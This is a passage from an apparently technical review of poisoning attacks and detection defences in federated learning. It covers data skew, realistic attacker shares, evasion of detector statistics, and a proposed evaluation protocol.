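When clients took several steps, skew lowered the results of DnC and SignGuard by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training makes large malicious deviations easier to detect, though the two sets of runs also differed in length. Either way, a detector's result under one training scheme is weak evidence of how it will do under another.

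Skew also changes how attacks rank by damage. On MNIST with one local step, sign flipping lowered average accuracy to 51.5% with identically distributed data and 42.3% with skew. MinSum, which keeps its updates within the spread of the honest ones, was nearly harmless with identically distributed data (87.9%) but was the most damaging attack with skew (26.0%). A test on identically distributed data can therefore miss the most harmful attacks under skew.

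No defence in the table does well on every measure. Against the seven data-poisoning attacks, again on skewed CIFAR-10 data with one step, Multi-Krum held average attack success to 8.8%, but accuracy was only 52.0%. Norm clipping kept accuracy at 74.7%, but average attack success was 52.6%.

The benchmark doesn't report false positive rates, and it covers only one level of skew. Results at other levels are hard to combine. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, notes that papers set the skew parameter α to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and differ in whether they give more weight to clients with more data.

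### What share of clients can an attacker control?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers from 5 to 24 of 50 clients, or 10% to 48%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for systems that train on phones. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked phones, and then keep the attack code compatible with an app that changes often. The paper puts the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, which require control of the phone's software.

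At these shares, poisoned data lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by at most 2 points on three datasets. Manipulated updates lowered it by 10 points on FEMNIST, 9 on a shopping dataset and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems generous given a loss of 10 points. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with norm clipping or a standard robust rule, attacks by even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than a point in most settings. They studied only attacks on overall accuracy, so the result doesn't cover backdoors.

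Their estimate also assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a hijacked real one at $100. In its tests, adding 1,458 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones cost $1,458, gave the attacker 30% of all clients, and lowered accuracy by 17 points despite a limit on update length. Hijacking 5% of 3,400 real clients cost $17,000 and lowered accuracy by 3 points. If these prices are roughly right, the share of clients an attacker can realistically control depends mainly on how hard it is to register a fake one.

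In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) settled on 1% to 10% malicious clients, with the server picking clients at random. They object to tests in which attackers take part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients each time, the chance that a given client takes part in five particular rounds is only 1 in 100,000. But different attackers can be picked in different rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that all five rounds include at least one of them is about 13%.

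Under these conditions, backdoors became less reliable, especially on tabular data, and some visibly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Several still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues used plain averaging throughout, so their results concern the size of the threat and don't test any detector.

The harm from a given share of attackers also depends on the task. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Under plain averaging, attackers did no measurable harm when they made up less than 2% of clients, but serious harm when they made up 20%. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that poisoned data from up to 5% of clients hardly affected accuracy.

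Hospitals differ because one malicious client in a federation of ten is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely there, since contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

If 0.1% of clients are malicious, a detector that catches all of them but also rejects 1% of honest clients will reject about ten honest clients for every malicious one.

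### Artificial and natural differences between clients

*Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) reports that Dirichlet splits are still the most common way to simulate differences between clients, even though they model only label skew. Some researchers add noise to each client's images or rotate them, but this is also a guess at how real clients differ.

Khan and colleagues defend Dirichlet splits as the more realistic of two popular ways to divide a dataset among clients. The other method assigns clients to groups, one per class, and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients then have almost equal amounts of data, usually hold every class, and closely resemble the others in their group. With a Dirichlet split, the amounts of data and the number of classes vary widely, as they do in FEMNIST. The choice also affects results. Under the same attack on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean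 reached 75% accuracy with the group method and 59% with the Dirichlet method, each at the strongest skew tested. The argument for realism rests only on labels and amounts of data, so it doesn't show whether Dirichlet clients differ in their inputs as real ones do.

FLDetector's results can depend heavily on the dataset. Its developers reported perfect detection on FEMNIST when the server used the median. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with 300 writers, 60 of them malicious, after adding slight noise to the images or the labels. FLDetector missed every attacker and rejected no honest client. With the same kinds of noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it made no mistakes.

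They explain that honest updates lie farther apart on FEMNIST, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. The error rates fit this explanation, since FLDetector keeps every client when its scores appear to form a single group. Other settings may also have differed from the original test. But if slight noise can reduce detection from perfect to none, we can't rely on the original result for new data.

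Hospitals can differ in more ways than FEMNIST's writers. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images from hospitals in several regions, and each client is one hospital or clinic. The images vary with the camera, patients and clinical protocol. A Dirichlet split of the pooled images would scatter each camera's images across all the clients, so a detector that wrongly flags updates from a client with an unusual camera could pass a test on that split.

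Deployed systems would provide the best evidence of how well a detector works, but only if they run one. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that practical applications, such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri, used only plain averaging. Three of the 14 software platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust rule such as Krum, but what the software supports may differ from what live systems use.

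### Attackers who know the statistic

An attacker who has read about a detector knows which numbers the server will compute. Suppose there are k of them, and the update has d entries. A small change v to the update changes each number by approximately the dot product of v with that number's gradient. Keeping all k numbers fixed puts k linear conditions on v, so at least d − k independent directions remain free. If k is 22 and d is 11 million, more than 99.999% of the directions remain free.

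Free directions are a problem only if some of them are harmful. Let h be the direction that does the most harm, scaled to length 1, and let ρ be the length of the part of h that lies in the span of the k gradients. For small changes of a given size, an attacker that keeps all k numbers fixed can do at most

√(1 − ρ²)

of the harm it could do without a detector. If h has no particular relation to the statistics, ρ² is about k/d, and the detector prevents about a millionth of the harm. If ρ is 0.99, it prevents 86%. A statistic therefore protects the model only if doing harm forces the statistic to change. In the earlier example with two parameters, the second coordinate gives complete protection against an attack on that coordinate (ρ = 1) and none against an attack on the first (ρ = 0).

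This count can make a detector look weaker than it is. The distance between an update and the subspace of honest updates is a single number, but with C classes, keeping it at zero leaves only C − 1 directions free. The count of d − 1 is wrong here because zero is the minimum distance, so any step out of the subspace increases it. A single number can therefore constrain almost the whole update if honest clients are at its minimum. In practice, sampling noise keeps honest clients near the minimum rather than at it, and the server has to allow attackers the same margin.

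An attacker that knows the method can look up a published threshold, but if the threshold depends on the current round's median, an attacker that can't see the other clients' updates has to estimate it. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers see honest updates before sending their own. This favours statistics that compare clients within a round, although an attacker that controls several clients can estimate the honest range from those clients' clean data.

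Some developers have tested their defences against attackers who knew how they worked. TinyGuard's simulated attacker could not both match the fingerprint and do much harm, and informed attackers had almost no success against FedMAST on FEMNIST. But these tests were not independent, since the developers ran them on their own defences.

### Checking updates that the server can't see

Half the platforms Chen and colleagues list support secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. The server can still compute statistics of the sum, but they are much less sensitive. If a statistic adds up across clients, as the average entry of an update does, and one attacker shifts its value by six standard deviations, then in a sum over m clients the shift stays the same while the honest noise grows by a factor of √m. The table shows the error rates of the best balanced detector,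 assuming the values are independent and normally distributed.

| Clients in the sum | Shift in standard deviations | False positive and miss rates, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 38% |

The server could collect separate sums over small groups, which would make detection more sensitive but reduce privacy somewhat. Even then, the sums would show only that someone in a group looks suspicious, and rejecting the group would also reject its honest members.

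Alternatively, each client could send its k numbers openly, with a cryptographic proof that they match the hidden update. Without the proof, a malicious client could report typical values. Statistics that need only addition and multiplication suit such proofs best, such as the update's squared length, the squared length of each layer, and the dot product with the current shared model. FLDetector's prediction error may also qualify, because it is the length of the vector left after subtracting one hidden update and a vector the server already knows from another hidden update. Sorting entries, counting signs and finding singular values take many more operations to prove, and tests that run a client's model on sample inputs are even harder.

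The protocol must also exclude rejected clients before it reveals the sum. All of this adds to the communication and computation that secure aggregation already requires, which Dang and colleagues describe as a burden for small devices. The open numbers can also leak information, such as which classes a client holds.

### A test that could decide between the views

In a fair test, one group would design the detector and another would try to defeat it. The test could use data from 300 FEMNIST writers, as Khan and colleagues did, and then images grouped by hospital.

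1. **Fixed settings.** The developers tune the detector on other clients, then publish the code, the thresholds and the number of attackers it assumes. They can't change anything afterwards.
2. **Natural and reshuffled clients.** Testers run the detector on the natural clients, and again after exchanging images between clients at random within each class. Every client keeps its class mix and amount of data but loses its own handwriting or camera.
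3. **No attack.** All clients take part honestly for 200 rounds, and the testers publish each client's rejection rate. They record what the detector would reject but keep every client in training.
4. **Unfamiliar attacks.** A second team chooses attacks that the developers did not use, including poisoned data, manipulated updates and backdoors. It tries them with 1%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious.
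5. **An informed attacker.** A third team knows the code and thresholds but sees only its own clients' data and updates. It has a fixed computing budget. The testers compare the harm it does with the harm it does to a server that only limits the length of updates.

The runs without attack test invariance. If each of the 300 writers had a 5% chance of rejection in each round, independently of the other rounds, the chance that any of them would be rejected in more than 12% of 200 rounds would be less than 1%. Several writers with rejection rates of 30% or more would therefore show that the statistic is not invariant. If such writers appear in the natural split but not in the reshuffled one, the detector handles label skew but not differences in the inputs.

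Supporters of detection would have a strong case if the detector rejected updates from all natural clients at similar rates, caught most of the unfamiliar attacks, and held the informed attacker to clearly less harm than the length limit did. If only the informed attacker got through, the detector would still be useful against careless attackers and faulty clients. The sceptics would be right to prefer the length limit if the informed attacker did as much harm under detection as under the limit, and the detector also rejected most updates from some honest hospitals.
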